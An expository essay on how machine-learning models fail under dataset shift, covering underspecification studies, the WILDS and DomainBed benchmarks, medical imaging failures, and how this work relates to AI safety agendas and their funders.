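D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, changing only the random seed between copies. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

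| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings and positions) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied about 20 times as widely among the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones.

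Still, underspecification explains the differences between copies much better than it explains the overall drop. On pixelated images, the average ResNet-50 lost 56 percentage points of accuracy, while two copies typically differed by only two or three. Every copy shared nearly all of the loss, so a developer could not have avoided it by choosing a different random seed.

In one of the smaller, medical experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a diabetic retinopathy model on images from the United States and India, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between versions on the new camera (287 test examples) than on the ordinary test set (3,712), and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). When they compared two versions in detail, calibration was nearly identical on the four familiar types of camera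 but clearly different on the fifth. Two clinics with that camera could therefore need different thresholds, even if their models had the same test results.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten versions of a model for skin conditions and compared their accuracy within each Fitzpatrick skin type. For type IV, accuracy varied more between versions than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03). For types II, III and V, chance could explain the variation. With four such tests, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in nine, so the type IV result is weak evidence. The paper calls the skin results exploratory.

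Researchers also reported underspecification in models that use hospital records and in language models, where reliance on gender stereotypes varied with the random seed. Training runs on the Camelyon17 tissue slides had a similar problem, since results at four hospitals did not predict which runs would do well at the fifth.

The paper has close ties to medical practice. Most of its authors were at Google, and others were from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and Aravind Eye Hospital. They cite the surgical-ink study, the hidden-stratification study of chest drains and the fieldwork in Thai eye clinics. They consider the problem urgent because models behave unexpectedly badly in real use, and they conclude that developers need to test a medical model in the setting where it will be used.

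### Why WILDS uses shifts from real applications

In 2020, many robustness tests used artificial shifts. Researchers recoloured handwritten digits, added noise to photographs, or trained a network on cartoons and tested it on photos. The WILDS paper described such tests as useful for controlled experiments because they change one thing at a time, but success on them may not carry over to real applications. Some models performed well on corrupted images but not on a different dataset, and one training method that helped on a standard image collection consistently reduced performance on satellite images.

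The team therefore worked with specialists in each field to choose ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice.

| Dataset | Input | What the model predicts | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera-trap photo | Species | Camera |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slide | Tumour | Hospital |
| RxRx1 | Image of cells | Which gene researchers altered | Experimental batch |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecule | Results of laboratory tests | Molecular scaffold (the core structure) |
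| GlobalWheat | Photo of wheat | Position of the wheat heads | Place and time |
| CivilComments | Online comment | Whether it is toxic | Demographic group |
| FMoW | Satellite image | Land use | Year and region |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Wealth | Country, and town or countryside |
| Amazon | Product review | Sentiment | Reviewer |
| Py150 | Computer code | What comes next | Code repository |

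A dataset had to meet three conditions: the shift had to reduce accuracy substantially, the test had to resemble a real use, and there had to be some prospect of solving the problem. To meet the third condition, the training data come from several sources, or domains, each identified by a label, so that a method can try to learn what stays the same between them.

*WILDS* describes all these shifts with one formula. If P_d is the distribution of data in domain d, such as one hospital, then

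training distribution = sum over all domains of q_d × P_d

where q_d is the share of the training data from that domain. The test distribution has the same form but different shares. In domain generalisation, the test domains had a share of zero in training, as with a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, every test domain was in the training data, but in a different proportion.

For subpopulation shift, the team usually scores a model on the group where it does worst. In one example using satellite images, accuracy was 55.3% for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. If nine in ten test images came from the Americas, the average would be 53%, and the poor result for Africa would barely lower it.

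The applied failures directly influenced WILDS. Its introduction uses the pneumonia and camera-trap studies to explain why models need to work in new places, and Sara Beery, who led the camera-trap study, is one of its authors. But only one of the ten datasets, Camelyon17, involves diagnosing patients, and none contains X-rays, mammograms or hospital records.

WILDS excludes datasets whose shifts caused no appreciable loss of performance when tested, such as driving scenes from different locations and Yelp reviews by different users. It is therefore evidence that harmful shifts occur in many fields, but it cannot show what proportion of shifts are harmful.

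### Ordinary training is hard to beat

WILDS reported that models still lost accuracy, including on the Camelyon17 tissue slides, with existing methods designed for distribution shift.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, researchers at Facebook, had reached a similar result on other data a few months earlier. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets and nine algorithms. Their tests included ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, which pools all the training data and minimises the average error. When they implemented it carefully, it matched the best results on every dataset.

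Earlier comparisons had been hard to trust because researchers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing a model's settings. For example, a method may have a setting for how strongly to penalise differences between hospitals. If researchers choose the value that works best at the test hospital, they are using diagnoses that a hospital installing a new model would not yet have, so the method looks better than it would in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for domain generalisation is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

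Ordinary training may be hard to beat because the special methods have little to learn from. Three hospitals provide thousands of images but only three examples of how hospitals differ, and a fourth may differ in some other way.

Later medical studies are mostly consistent with this. The chest X-ray and glaucoma studies from 2025 and 2026 found no reliable gain from using a different type of network, penalizing features that reveal the hospital, or adding a second training collection.

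The gains in 2026 came mostly from methods aimed at a known change, such as colour, or from using local data. The further training that made pathology models more robust suggests that more general improvements may be possible, but a method that handles variation in tissue stains may not help models that predict sepsis.

### Rare disasters and routine updates

A second safety agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), updated the list from 2016. It emphasized "long-term and long-tail risks", where a long tail is a large number of individually rare events. The main examples in its robustness section are the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off share values, and self-driving cars, which have to obey stop signs but ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer.

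Hendrycks and colleagues gave several reasons not to delay work on safety. Early in a system's development, engineers make most of the decisions that determine its safety. Competing companies may neglect safety, as the researchers say Boeing did with the 737 MAX, which crashed twice and killed 346 people. Future systems will also be more closely connected, which could make extreme events worse.

The medical failures are almost absent from the agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues. It mentions medicine as a high-stakes setting, but for this it cites the original CheXNet report, which claimed radiologist-level performance. Its 210 references include neither the study that tested a rebuilt CheXNet at other hospitals nor the camera-trap study. It does cite WILDS as an existing benchmark, so the applied failures reached this agenda indirectly.

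"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety," by Hendrycks and colleagues, calls for benchmarks with unusual and extreme shifts, including some that people find hard. A hospital's priorities are different, because routine changes can also cause failures. A system built to survive a market crash might still have flagged too many women after the update to Grampian's mammography machines.

### How separate were the two concerns?

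Dataset shift would probably have become an urgent subject without any worry about long-term AI risk. The subject is older than the safety agendas. Much of the medical evidence appeared in medical journals, and researchers collected it for practical reasons. In *PLoS Medicine*, Zech and colleagues tested whether a pneumonia model would work at another hospital. Adamson and Smith warned in *JAMA Dermatology* about missed cancers on dark skin. Anyone planning to use such software would have had the same concerns. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge support only from a doctoral school and public funding bodies, including German and Canadian research agencies and IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence services.

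In machine learning, however, some of the same people work on both concerns. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both the 2016 and the 2021 safety agendas. Dan Hendrycks, who works on long-term risk and was lead author of the 2021 agenda, had earlier created ImageNet-C with Thomas Dietterich. This collection of corrupted photographs is one of the field's standard tests of ordinary robustness. D'Amour and colleagues used it for their stress tests, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend it.

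The research agendas also share funders. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, supported Paul Christiano's work on the 2016 agenda with a grant. Hendrycks had fellowships from the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funds research on catastrophic risks from AI. The two organisations later jointly funded a programme on safe learning-enabled systems.

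Some writers place dataset shift within the study of long-term risk. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines AI safety as a field concerned with long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, and includes robustness to distributional change among the field's problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses a broader definition that covers accidents of any size.

Researchers' stated motives are imperfect evidence of their actual concerns. Amodei and colleagues wanted to persuade machine-learning researchers, some of whom disliked talk of superintelligence, so they had a reason to emphasise practical problems regardless of what worried them most. Joint funding is also ambiguous, because a foundation worried about catastrophe and a government agency worried about unreliable software can pay for the same project, and readers can't tell from the grant which concern mattered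 more to the researcher.

The claim of independence therefore holds for the clinical work but not for machine-learning research as a whole. Since at least 2016, some of the people who set its agenda have had both concerns in mind, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

### What the failures contributed

Dataset shift was already a research field when the medical failures came to light. The 2009 book had been out for years, and even the first safety agenda to make the subject prominent came before the best-known failures. Other practical problems, such as spam, drove some of the early research.

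There is much stronger evidence that the failures supplied examples. Geirhos and colleagues, D'Amour and colleagues and the WILDS team all use them to explain why good test results can mislead, although the security papers and the two safety agendas mainly use other cases. The failures' influence on benchmarks was narrower still. Camera traps and tissue slides each became a WILDS dataset, but the other eight datasets came from elsewhere, and the tissue-slide dataset, Camelyon17, began as a competition to find tumours, not as a response to a failed product.

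The failures plausibly also drew attention and money, but the evidence is weak. The pneumonia study clearly got attention from machine-learning researchers, and Geirhos and colleagues single it out in their reference list for showing the importance of testing medical models in new settings. But biased face recognition, the Amazon hiring tool and self-driving cars were in the news in the same years, and would have made people interested in unreliable models anyway.

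The evidence that these failures influenced research funding is weaker, because the acknowledgements in these papers name the funders but don't explain why they funded the work. A proper test would compare calls for research proposals from before and after 2018 and check which failures they mention. A programme explicitly justified by hospital failures would be good evidence, unlike a grant to someone who later wrote about those failures.
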